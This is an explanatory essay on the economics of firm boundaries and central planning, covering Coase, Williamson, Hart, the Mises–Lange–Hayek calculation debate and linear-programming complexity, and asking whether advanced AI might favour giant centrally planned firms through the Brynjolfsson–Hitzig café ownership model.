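# Will Advanced AI Shift Production from Markets to Giant Centrally Planned Firms?

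## Why do firms exist, and what decides how large they grow?

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why companies exist, what work they do themselves and what they buy from others. Companies coordinate production with each other mostly through prices and contracts. For example, a bakery buys flour from a mill at a price both accept. Inside a company, managers direct the work, so the bakery's staff don't bid for oven time. Economists call the line between what a company does itself and what it buys from others the firm boundary.

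That line differs between industries, and technology is one of the things that move it. Advanced AI may move it again, but people disagree about which way. Some expect giant planners, which are very large companies or states that allocate a substantial part of an economy's resources by internal direction. Others expect smaller firms that trade through AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as searching, negotiating or buying on someone's behalf. Both sides reason from the same theory, which goes back to 1937.

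### The cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms need managers to allocate resources if prices do it so well. In economics textbooks, workers and materials move to wherever they fetch the highest price, but a factory workman usually moves between departments because a manager told him to, without any change in prices.

Coase began by questioning three simple explanations for why firms exist. Some people may like working under a boss, but more seem to want independence. Others may like giving orders, but then they would pay to do it, and most are paid instead. Sales taxes favour large firms because they apply to trades between companies but not to the same transfers within one, though Coase doubted that taxes had brought firms into existence.

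Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. The costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing, monitoring and enforcing contracts are usually called transaction costs. A firm replaces a long series of contracts with a single one, in which an employee agrees, for a wage, to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. The employer can decide the details later, once it knows what needs doing. Coase thought this flexibility mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance, whereas few employers could list months ahead everything they will want from a clerk.

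Running work inside one organisation also has costs, called internal coordination costs, which come from reporting, supervision, delay, distorted information and staff whose aims differ from the company's. Under Coase's rule, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it.

### A make-or-buy example

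Suppose a company makes pumps and needs an electric motor for each one. A specialist sells motors for 100 each (all numbers here are invented). Buying adds 12 per motor in transaction costs, for vetting the supplier, negotiating the contract, inspecting deliveries and chasing late ones. The company could make each motor itself for 104, which is more than the specialist's price because it makes fewer motors. Supervision and internal paperwork would add another 6.

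| | Price or production cost | Cost of coordinating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 | 12 (transaction costs) | 112 |
| Make | 104 | 6 (internal coordination costs) | 110 |

So the company makes its own motors, even though the specialist is better at making them. A company makes a part when the cost of making it (*M*) plus internal coordination costs (*C*) is less than the purchase price (*B*) plus transaction costs (*T*), or equivalently, when *M* − *B* is less than *T* − *C*. Here the company spends 4 more to make the motors than the specialist charges, but saves 6 in coordination.

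The firm applies this rule to each transaction separately, which stops it from growing forever. If the company also brings casings, seals and packaging in-house, its managers have more to keep track of. If internal coordination costs for the next part then reach 9 and the other figures stay the same, making the part costs 113 and buying it costs 112, so the company buys it. The margin in the base case is also thin. If transaction costs alone fell by 3, the company would go back to buying the motor from the specialist. A technology that cut both transaction and coordination costs could favour either making or buying.

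Coase gave several reasons why a firm's internal costs should rise with its size. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the last. An overstretched manager also puts people and machines to the wrong uses. A large firm may have to pay more for talent, because some people would rather head a small business of their own than a department in someone else's. He expected these problems to grow as a firm's operations spread over more places, became less alike or faced more frequent price changes.

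### Hold-up, and a coal mine

Coase's account does not specify which transactions are expensive to carry out on a market, so anyone can explain any arrangement after the fact by appealing to transaction costs. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the American economist Oliver Williamson conceded that this had given the idea a bad name. He himself identified the conditions that make a market contract break down.

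The first condition is that nobody can foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. The second is opportunism, which means exploiting such a gap when the stakes are high enough. Williamson granted that most people do what they say most of the time, but the theory concerns the exceptions. The third and most important condition is asset-specific investment, which is spending on equipment, skills or a location that would be worth much less with any other trading partner. A buyer may begin with a dozen bidders, but once one of them has built a plant around that buyer's needs, the two have few good alternatives to each other.

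Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, gives an example in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). A power plant locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal, and the two companies sign a long contract covering quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and the contract does not cover them all. Ten years later, ash proves to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, but hauling coal from another mine would be very expensive, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up.

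The damage can begin before anyone mines coal. A plant owner who foresees the danger may instead build at an equal distance from several mines, and pay more for transport every year to avoid depending on one of them.

From cases like this, Williamson predicted that companies would buy standard goods on the market and bring a transaction in-house when it depends on investments specific to it and large, unforeseen disturbances are likely. In many intermediate cases, they would use long-term contracts with credible commitments on each side. By 2006 researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests, and Williamson described the results as broadly supportive. He was assessing his own research programme, though the count comes from other people's surveys of the literature.

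### What ownership adds

Suppose the power plant buys the mine. The plant's owner still cannot give the mine's manager instructions for every case. Sanford Grossman and Hart, and later Hart with John Moore, argued that the buyer of an asset gains the right to decide how it is used in every case that a contract does not cover. They called such rights residual control rights and defined ownership as holding them. The plant's owner can now order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses.

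If the plant buys the mine from its manager and keeps her on as an employee, she has less reason to come up with ideas for running it better. As the owner, she could try an idea and keep the gains, but as an employee she needs her boss's permission, and the boss can demand a share of the gains in return. Whether the purchase makes sense depends on whether the plant's or the manager's effort and investment matter more. In some cases the mine should buy the plant instead. The purchase also achieves little if nobody else can run the mine, because its manager can hold up the plant just as effectively whether she owns the mine or works for the plant.

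Williamson located the loss mainly in costly disputes after something has gone wrong. Grossman, Hart and Moore assumed that the two sides would bargain sensibly at that point. In their formal model of who should own what, the loss comes earlier, because people invest less when they expect to lose the gains.

According to a VoxEU article on the 2016 prize, nearly all of Hart's recent work leaves residual control rights aside because of an objection from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Roughly, they showed that two parties who can foresee what is at stake in money terms could write a contract that gets round the gaps, even if they could not describe each contingency in advance. Ownership would then matter much less. Real companies seldom write such contracts, and economists have not agreed on why.

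### Why one firm cannot simply absorb the rest

A simple argument seems to favor merging all firms into one. A large firm could buy a small one, let it work exactly as before, and intervene only when that would help. The combined firm would then never do worse than the two separate firms, and would sometimes do better. The same reasoning applies to each further purchase, until one company owns everything.

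Williamson replied that this plan rests on promises nobody can enforce. The new owner promises to let the acquired business keep its own profits, but the owner controls the accounts and can change the reported profit through depreciation charges and internal prices. The acquired managers promise to look after machines they no longer own, but neglect is noticed late and is hard to prove. The owner also promises to intervene only when useful and to share the benefit honestly. The larger company also offers more room for office politics. The strong incentives of an independent business therefore weaken when someone buys it, whatever the buyer intends. Anyone who forecasts a single AI-run firm has to explain which of these promises AI would make enforceable.

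### The view from Mars

Firms direct a great deal of economic activity internally, despite the limits on them. In *Organizations and Markets*, the American economist Herbert Simon (1991) imagined a visitor from Mars approaching Earth with a telescope that shows social structures. Firms appear as solid green areas, market transactions as red lines between them, and the authority of bosses over workers as pale blue lines. Most of what the visitor sees is green, whether over the United States, the Soviet Union, urban China or the European Community, because nearly everyone is an employee. The visitor would report "large green areas interconnected by red lines" and might be surprised to hear people call this a market economy. Simon thought "organizational economy" was a better name.

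He added that the view over central Africa or rural India would instead show small green areas and many black dots for families and villages close to self-sufficiency. *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, pairs this with International Labour Organization figures. About 60% of the world's workers have informal jobs. In low-income countries the share is close to 90%, and fewer than 20% of workers have waged or salaried work. Organisations that direct large numbers of employees are mostly found in richer economies.

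Simon's picture shows how many people work under direction, but not much about how many separate owners direct them. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million American firms with between one and 499 employees in 2023, along with 30.4 million business establishments that had no employees. The establishments without employees took in nearly $1.8 trillion, equal to 6.4% of GDP, though this somewhat overstates their share of the economy because revenue includes the cost of inputs. Businesses with 500 employees or fewer account for 46% of private-sector jobs, according to the Pew Research Center, so somewhat more than half of those jobs are in larger firms. From Mars, the American green area, which is split into millions of separately owned pieces, would look like the Soviet one, most of which had a single owner.

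### Four meanings of "bigger"

People who say that firms are getting bigger may mean any of four things, and AI could affect each of them differently.

Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive stages of production that could be separate firms, such as a mine and the plant it supplies. Coase distinguished it from combination, in which one firm takes over work previously organised by two firms that did not trade with each other. The sign of more vertical integration would be that companies buy less from outsiders per dollar of sales, because they do internally what they used to buy.

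Common ownership of plants along a production chain is weak evidence that goods move between them. In *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, Atalay, Hortacsu and Syverson (2012) examined about 6.3 million shipments from American plants whose owners also owned plants or shops further down the same chain. They counted a shipment as internal if the owner had a suitable establishment in the destination postcode, which is a fairly generous test. About half of the upstream plants still reported no internal shipments, and the median plant's internal share was 0.4% of shipments. Slightly more than 1% of plants supplied only their owners. The authors suggest that common ownership mainly spreads management skill and know-how. Their shipment data come from 1993 and 1997 and cover goods, so services may differ, but measures of vertical integration should include what moves within the firm as well as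 ownership.

Sales concentration is the share of an industry's sales made by its largest firms. Economists also measure concentration in jobs or assets. Researchers can detect a change in sales concentration by comparing the top firms' share over time, using data such as the Census Bureau's tables on the largest firms from its 2022 Economic Census. Concentration can rise without a change in vertical integration, for instance when one restaurant chain takes customers from another.

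Headcount is the number of people a firm employs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Data By Firm Size Class* sorts firms into nine classes, from one to four employees up to 1,000 or more. A rising share of jobs in the top class would show that large employers were growing relative to smaller ones. AI could make headcount a very misleading measure of firm size, since a company might double its sales while cutting staff.

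The last meaning is centralised decision-making, or how much head office decides rather than leaving to plants, shops and teams. Large firms can be decentralised. The Chinese appliance maker Haier reorganised more than 80,000 employees into over 4,000 self-managing units, each with its own profit and loss account, according to the business school IMD's *Coase vs. Claude and The Future of the Firm* (2026). To detect a change in centralisation, researchers would have to ask both plants and headquarters who sets prices, hires staff and approves spending. *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* describes how the US Census Bureau sent its management survey to each plant's physical address in 2010 and 2015 so that researchers could compare plants within the same firm. A fall in the amount plant managers can spend without head office's approval would be a clear sign of centralisation.

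Some made-up events show how the four can come apart.

| Event | Vertical integration | Sales concentration | Headcount of the firm | Central decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carmaker buys its seat supplier and leaves the supplier's managers in charge | Up | Same | Up | Same |
| Two rival carmakers merge | Same | Up | Up | Depends on who decides afterwards |
| A software company doubles its market share with the same staff | Same | Up | Same | Same |
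| A supermarket chain's head office takes over pricing from store managers | Same | Same | Same | Up |

### Two predictions about AI

Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger because they reduce the cost of organising work at a distance. He added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising work within a firm and the cost of using markets. If the telephone reduced the cost of using markets by more, it would make firms smaller.

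AI looks like an invention of this sort. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes technology companies that already plan vehicle fleets and data centres by solving problems with millions of variables, and finds little sign of this planning stopping. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply, and they expect large shifts in what companies make themselves and what they buy.

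One prediction is that AI will cut internal coordination costs more than it cuts transaction costs. The largest firms would then make more and more of what they now buy, and some would become giant planners. The rival prediction is that AI agents will cut transaction costs more, so companies will buy much of what they now make and production will move to smaller firms.

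## Why did most economists conclude that an economy cannot be centrally planned?

If large firms kept making more of what they now buy, a single organisation would eventually direct the whole economy. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether that could work, in the socialist calculation debate. They had a state planner in mind, but most of their arguments apply to any giant planner.

Critics of planning raised four objections, which people often treat as one. A planner would have no meaningful prices for machines and materials. It could not gather the knowledge it needs. The calculations would take too long. The people working under the planner would have little incentive to report honestly or take risks. Faster computers directly help only with the calculations.

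### Prices without owners

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). In it, he imagined a state that owns every factory and mine but lets people trade consumer goods. He accepted that such a state could choose between finished goods. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and a government can decide whether it prefers wine or oil. The difficulty is deciding how to produce them, because most factories make unfinished goods for other factories.

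His example was a new railway. Suppose one route needs 10,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, and another needs 6,000 tonnes and 3 million hours (these numbers are invented). If steel costs 500 a tonne and labour costs 10 an hour, the first route costs 25 million and the second 33 million. If steel instead costs 3,000 a tonne, the first costs 50 million and the second 48 million. The planner cannot choose without knowing what the steel would be worth in its other uses.

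In a market, the price of steel comes from owners who bid for it with their own money. Mises argued that no real price can form when a state coal syndicate supplies a state iron syndicate, because neither owns what it trades. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) sets out his reasoning that without private ownership there is no market for the means of production, without that market no prices reflect scarcity, and without those prices nobody can work out which production method is the most economical.

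Some socialists wanted to count hours of labour instead. Mises objected that this ignores the scarcity of materials. If each unit of a raw material takes an hour to produce, a good made with eight hours of work and two units of the material counts as ten hours, and so does a good made with nine hours of work and one unit. But the first uses twice as much of the material, which may be scarce. He also thought only a market could establish how many hours of simple work equal an hour of skilled work.

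Mises thought central planning could work only if nothing ever changed, because planners could then keep copying the pattern of production that the last market had left behind. He did not think any real economy was like that.

### Lange's planning board

Economists already knew how to describe an economy as a set of equations with prices among the unknowns. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto counted 70,699 equations for just 100 people and 700 goods, in a passage quoted in Hayek's *Individualism and Economic Order*. He concluded that the only practical way to solve them was to watch what the market did.

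In 1936 and 1937 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed another way. Abba Lerner and Fred Taylor worked on similar ideas, so the plan is often called the Lange-Lerner scheme. It runs as follows:

1. People choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like, so ordinary markets set wages and the prices of consumer goods.
2. A central board publishes a price for everything else, such as steel and machines. The first list can be arbitrary.
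3. Managers of state firms treat these prices as fixed. They use the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for.
4. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.
5. Managers recalculate, and the board repeats the process until shortages and surpluses vanish.

Suppose the board prices steel at 500 a tonne, and buyers order 120,000 tonnes while the mills offer only 100,000. The board raises the price to 550. Some builders switch to timber and the mills restart old furnaces, so orders fall to 112,000 tonnes and output rises to 108,000. If both sides keep responding at the same rate, raising the price another 12.50 closes the gap. The board can do this without knowing how to make steel. Lange accepted that planners need prices, and suggested that a future planning ministry put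 up a statue of Mises.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, replied in 1940. Hayek granted that trial and error might work if conditions stayed the same for long periods. But he argued that conditions change daily, so prices must adjust quickly. A new price could take effect only after managers had sent in reports, officials had checked them and everyone had received the new list. The board would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, so a sudden local shortage would leave the official price unchanged, and no manager could justify paying extra to relieve it.

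Many goods don't fit Lange's scheme. Factories and shipyards make much machinery and most ships to order, and seldom make the same thing twice in a short time. The board would have no general shortage or surplus to observe, so to set a price it would have to examine the estimates of every possible supplier and buyer. Hayek also objected that Lange treated the cheapest production method as already known, when somebody has to discover it. In a market, a newcomer with a cheaper method can undercut existing producers, but under Lange's scheme it would first have to persuade the board to lower the price.

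Lange returned to the dispute in a 1967 essay. *The Computer and the Market* proposed solving the equations on an electronic computer "in less than a second" and called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age. Alibaba's founder Jack Ma has made a similar case for big data and AI, according to Conversable Economist. Lange admitted that some problems would be too large for any computer and would have to stay with the market. A fast computer also needs current data, which Hayek had already argued no central office could collect.

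### Knowledge scattered among many people

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that economists had mistaken the problem. The facts about resources, techniques and wants are scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, a difficulty now known as the knowledge problem. If one mind had all these facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic.

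Hayek was thinking mainly of knowledge about particular circumstances, rather than scientific knowledge, which he agreed a committee of experts might command. A shipper knows which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. A manager knows of an idle machine, or a colleague whose skills are going to waste. Such facts may be useful for only a few days. They also disappear from statistics, because statisticians have to combine items that differ in location or quality.

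Letting the person on the spot decide solves only part of the problem, since that person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek thought prices supplied this information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and existing users cut back. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any of them know why the price of tin rose.

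The tin example shows how much a price can do, but tin users often want to know more. A manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a product wants to know if the shortage will last a month or ten years, and can't tell from today's price alone. Prices also reflect people's wants only to the extent that they have money to spend.

Later followers of Hayek put more emphasis on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, a furnace operator who judges by the look of the flame could not report that skill to a planning board even if she wanted to.

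### How hard is the calculation?

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate the best use of limited resources, now called linear programming. A planner chooses the quantity *x* of each product to maximise *c·x* subject to *Ax ≤ b*, where *c* lists what a unit of each product is worth, *A* lists how much of each resource that unit uses, and *b* lists how much of each resource there is.

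Suppose a workshop has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours. A table is worth 3 and takes two machine hours and one labour hour. A chair is worth 2 and takes one hour of each. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, worth 180 in total. With one more machine hour, the workshop could make 21 tables and 59 chairs, worth 181, so a machine hour is worth 1.

Economists call that figure a shadow price. Nobody bought or sold the machine, yet the planner now has a price for using it, which partly answers Mises. But to calculate that price, the planner first needs a value for every final product and an accurate recipe for making it, so Hayek's objection still stands.

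In 2012, the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long such a calculation might take for a whole country (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*). For the best general methods he knew of, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough is proportional to (*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*), where *n* is the number of variables, *m* the number of constraints and *ε* the error the planner will tolerate. If constraints and variables grow together, the work grows as *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times the work.

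The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, a figure Shalizi took from the economist Alec Nove. A good commercial solver in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi assumed it would need only one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, there would be 12 billion variables, and the solver would need roughly a thousand years. Shalizi knew of no method that would make it easier to calculate only the prices, as Lange's board would.

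This estimate rests on a worst-case guarantee, which covers even the most awkward problem of a given size. Theorists have since improved the guarantee. Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed in 2019 that the work need grow only as roughly the 2.37th power, though practical solvers don't use their algorithm. The exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Work grows as | Extra work for a problem 1,000 times larger | Time, if the smaller problem takes one second |
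|---|---|---|
| *n*^3.5 | 30 billion times | 1,000 years |
| *n*^2.37 | 13 million times | 5 months |
| *n*² | 1 million times | 12 days |
| *n* | 1,000 times | 17 minutes |

Real production plans are also sparse, meaning each product uses only a few of the possible inputs. A table of 12 million products against 12 million inputs has 144 trillion entries. If each product uses 100 inputs, only 1.2 billion entries are nonzero, and a solver can skip the rest.

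Some newer solvers make repeated passes through the nonzero entries, improving the answer each time. A rough answer takes far fewer passes than a precise one. Shalizi's claim that accepting a rougher answer saves very little time is true of the methods he was discussing but much less true of these newer ones.

Practical solvers have handled very large problems in this way. In 2006 Jacek Gondzio and Andreas Grothey reported solving a financial planning problem with about a billion variables on a parallel computer by exploiting its regular structure. In 2024 Google described using its solver PDLP, which works by repeated passes, on problems with up to 12 billion nonzero entries. Shalizi's plan with 12 billion variables would have about 1.2 trillion nonzero entries at 100 inputs per product, a hundred times as many as the largest problem Google described. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty,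 but a linear plan on this scale no longer looks like it would take a thousand years to solve.

The harder problem is that real production isn't linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a minimum amount of fuel however few passengers it carries. Fixed costs like these violate the assumptions behind the fast methods, and no general method works well without those assumptions. Shalizi points out that markets also handle fixed costs badly, because such costs tend to produce monopolies.

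Planners could split the economy into parts and solve each one separately, ignoring some of the links between them. Each part would then look much like a firm, and the mismatches between parts would look much like those in a market. In a follow-up post, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi described the difficulties as "about scale, not principle" and expected more planning to become feasible as computing power grew.

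### Planning in hours of labour

In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), the economist Cottrell and the computer scientist Cockshott argued that the computers of their day could plan an economy, given efficient algorithms. They revived the idea of accounting in labour time.

One way to find the labour in each product is to start with a rough figure and keep correcting it. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 2 hours of direct work and 0.1 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 1 hour and 0.1 tonnes of steel. Counting direct work alone gives 2 hours for steel and 1 for coal. Adding the labour in the inputs gives 2.1 and 1.2, and another round gives 2.12 and 1.21. The true figures are about 2.121 and 1.212, so two corrections are nearly enough. Each round needs only one pass through the list of inputs, so the method remains fast for millions of products.

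Cottrell and Cockshott proposed that shops would set prices so that demand matched supply, and planners would expand production of goods that sold for more than their labour content, so consumers would influence what the economy made. Mises had written that no single mind could survey all the possibilities of production, and they replied that a planning agency need not rely on a human mind.

Their proposal is much quicker to compute than Shalizi's plan partly because it only adds up the labour used by production methods that somebody has already chosen. It doesn't choose the methods, and labour totals alone aren't enough to choose between methods that use different amounts of scarce materials, as Mises's example of two goods showed.

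### Honest reports and sensible risks

All of these schemes depend on data from people who may gain by distorting it. A factory manager who admits to spare capacity can expect a higher target next year. Shalizi saw no good mathematical remedy for managers who lie to planners about what they have and what they can make. Even honest records need cleaning, and *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on Soviet planning, mentions a researcher who complained that cleaning data took 90% of his time.

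Soviet managers often had strong incentives to do the wrong things. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* lists bonuses, promotions and moves to Moscow for success, and demotion or a posting to the provinces for failure. A manager judged on quantity would rather make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. But the review treats poor allocation as a larger problem than bad incentives. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, described another bad incentive in a foreword to Mises's essay. Planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so spending more raised its profit.

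Hayek worried that even honest and able managers would avoid promising risks. They would have no property of their own and would answer to officials who treated losses as a sign of failure. They would therefore be better off playing safe, and would care more about being able to justify a decision afterwards than about getting it right.

Some socialists replied that company directors also manage other people's property. Mises answered that successful directors usually own shares or hope to. Large private companies still have many of these problems, and Williamson gave weak incentives as one reason a single firm cannot simply absorb the rest. But a company that rewards its managers badly can lose customers to a rival, whereas a planner for the whole economy has no rivals.

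### How the verdict changed

For decades most economists thought Lange had won the debate. According to Mises Daily, which opposed his scheme, virtually all of them acclaimed it. In the standard postwar account, as Cottrell and Cockshott describe it, Mises claimed that planning was impossible, Hayek retreated to calling it impractical, and Lange refuted them both.

In 1985 the economist Don Lavoie argued that the two sides had been addressing different questions. Lange had shown how planners might find the right prices in an unchanging economy, while Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy adapts to change. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, Robert Heilbroner, a leading American socialist intellectual, wrote in *The New Yorker* in 1990: "It turns out, of course, that Mises was right."

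The Soviet collapse is strong evidence against planning by targets and quotas under a dictatorship. It is weaker evidence against the alternatives, because the Soviet Union never ran its economy on Lange's scheme and nobody came close to trying Kantorovich's optimal plan. Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, report that agreement that an economy cannot be centrally planned has faded since about 2010. The economist Duncan Foley, for instance, has argued that computers can handle calculations of the size Mises thought impossible.

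### Is Walmart a planned economy?

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued that planning on a huge scale already works inside large companies. They compared the size of Walmart's economy to that of Sweden or Switzerland. Managers direct goods between Walmart's stores, warehouses and lorries, so there is no bargaining between them.

Their contrasting case was the American retailer Sears. Its chairman, Eddie Lampert, split the company into competing divisions with their own profit accounts, and these fought over advertising space and drew up contracts with each other. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, but it had other troubles, including years of low investment in its shops, so the case only suggests that internal competition harmed the company.

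Mises answered this kind of argument in 1920. He wrote that the divisions of a large enterprise can keep separate accounts only because outside markets set the prices of the goods and labour they use. Walmart, for example, can look up what other companies pay for diesel, warehouse space and drivers, compare its costs with a rival's, and buy from outside when its own division does worse. Shalizi adds that profit gives a company one clear goal, while planners for a whole economy have to decide how much goods are worth relative to each other, such as how many towels are worth a nappy.

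Phillips and Rozworski show that central direction can handle enormous volumes of goods, but their example doesn't show how much of the surrounding market a planner could absorb before market prices stopped being useful. Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, argued in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that the need for outside prices limits how far any firm can grow. A company that became the only maker and only user of a component would have no outside price for it, and so no independent check on whether its factory made it economically. Shadow prices might fill part of the gap, but the company would have to calculate them from figures supplied by the same factory.

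## How could AI make central control more efficient?

A company can grow very large without replacing every market. It would still use outside prices to make decisions, as Walmart does, and would only have to direct its own work more cheaply than separate owners could arrange it. Some economists expect AI to help companies do this, partly by giving head offices knowledge that only local staff have today.

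### Who should own the cafés?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models this argument. It builds on the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, in which ownership matters because owners can expect to keep more of what their efforts produce.

One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. No contract can cover everything that might improve a café, such as how well its manager gets to know the neighbourhood's tastes. The model has three steps:

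1. The parties agree who will own the cafés.
2. Each party decides how much effort to invest, and bears the cost.
3. They run the business together and bargain over the proceeds.

Each party's share in the bargaining depends on what it could produce with fewer partners. The model calculates these shares with a formula called the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Because the managers cannot team up without headquarters, a manager receives a third of what her extra effort adds when all three parties work together, plus a sixth of what it adds when she works with headquarters alone, plus half of what it adds when she works by herself.

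The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a bit of extra effort is worth when the people working together control both cafés instead of one. If λ is 2, the effort is worth twice as much. The local autonomy parameter, α, measures how much a manager's effort in her own café is worth without headquarters, relative to what it is worth with headquarters. Her effort alone is worth nothing if α is 0 and just as much if α is 1.

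Suppose a manager's extra week of effort is worth *v* when she and headquarters control only her café. The table shows her reward for that week, excluding the part that comes from all three working together, which is the same whoever owns the cafés. The numbers are invented.

| Owner of the cafés | From working with headquarters | From working alone | Total if *v* = 60, α = 0.2 and λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
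| Headquarters | λ*v*/6 | 0 | 20 |
| The managers | *v*/6 | α*v*/2 | 16 |

Under central ownership, a manager loses her fallback because she can't run a café she doesn't own. But if the other manager left, she and headquarters would still control both cafés. Her reward is higher under central ownership when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, for example, λ has to exceed 1.6. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so if this condition holds, everyone invests more and the business produces more.

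### When only the manager knows

This version leaves out local knowledge, which Hayek thought no central office could collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig added it as another kind of asset. For example, a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which nobody else can own.

Central ownership then loses its advantage. If one manager leaves, headquarters still owns her café but doesn't know how to run it, so the other manager's effort is worth no more than if headquarters had a single café. In the example, a manager's reward under central ownership falls from 20 to 10, while a manager who owns her café still gets 16. Headquarters has the same incentives under both arrangements, since it can produce nothing without a manager. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ is.

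AI could change this by turning the manager's knowledge into something a company can own and copy. Sales data may reveal what customers want, and an AI model can learn a skilled worker's methods from transcripts of her work. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs) points out that nobody has to put those methods into words. AI learns from examples and stores the result in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which a company can copy between machines. Headquarters could then own each café together with the knowledge needed to run it, and the original condition, λ > 1 + 3α, would apply again.

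Codifying the knowledge is not enough to make central ownership better. If λ were only 1.2 in the café example, a manager would get 12 under central ownership and 16 under her own ownership. Central ownership would then be better only if headquarters' extra investment made up the difference. This is most likely to be a problem where sites have little to do with each other.

### How many cafés can headquarters handle?

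Even a headquarters with all the relevant knowledge may not be able to process it in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extended the model to *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* cafés at once. Only those *K* cafés produce the gains from coordination. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With two managers and enough capacity for both, this is λ > 1 + 3α again. For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the part in the second pair of brackets comes to about 1.204, and the threshold depends on *K* as follows:

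| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | λ must exceed about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If headquarters can process information from only 20 of the chain's 100 cafés (*K* = 20), coordination has to make a manager's effort six times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times. The paper cites signs that *K* is rising, such as AI models that can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up relevant facts in very large databases. But *K* has to grow with the company to keep the threshold low. If the chain grew to 1,000 cafés and *K* stayed at 100, the threshold would rise to about 12 times.

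The fall from 6.0 to 1.2 depends on the harsh assumption that when headquarters owns a café it can't process, that café's manager gains nothing from working with headquarters alone. A real chain could leave the other 80 managers to run their cafés as before and give up only the gains from coordination. The threshold would then be about 2.0 at *K* = 20 and still 1.2 at *K* = 100. More processing capacity would still favour central ownership, but by much less.

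### How far the model reaches

In the model, central ownership is always better above the threshold, but it can also be better below it if headquarters' own investment matters enough. With a threshold of 6.0, for example, central ownership could still be better when λ is 5.

The model also gives the benefits of AI to headquarters, which gains both the managers' knowledge and the capacity to use it, while α stays the same. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the work, Goldfarb objected that tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. For example, a franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many of the local routines. With AI, a restaurant owner might forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does. Goldfarb also found no specific reason in the original argument why AI would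 spread less widely than personal computers or the internet did.

In the model, better tools would let local managers do more alone, which would raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for 100 cafés would rise from 1.2 to 1.8, even if headquarters could handle them all. For two cafés, it would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also move from headquarters to local sites, but they still expect centralisation to prevail where sites depend heavily on each other.

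The model is also limited to comparing possible owners of the same cafés, and leaves out competition between companies for customers. All the parties end up working together whoever owns the cafés, so separate ownership never leads to badly coordinated decisions and only changes how much people invest beforehand. If AI systems did the managers' jobs and worked equally hard for any owner, ownership would matter much less in the model. The authors reply that contracts between machines would also have gaps, so it would still matter who could decide what to do in unforeseen cases.

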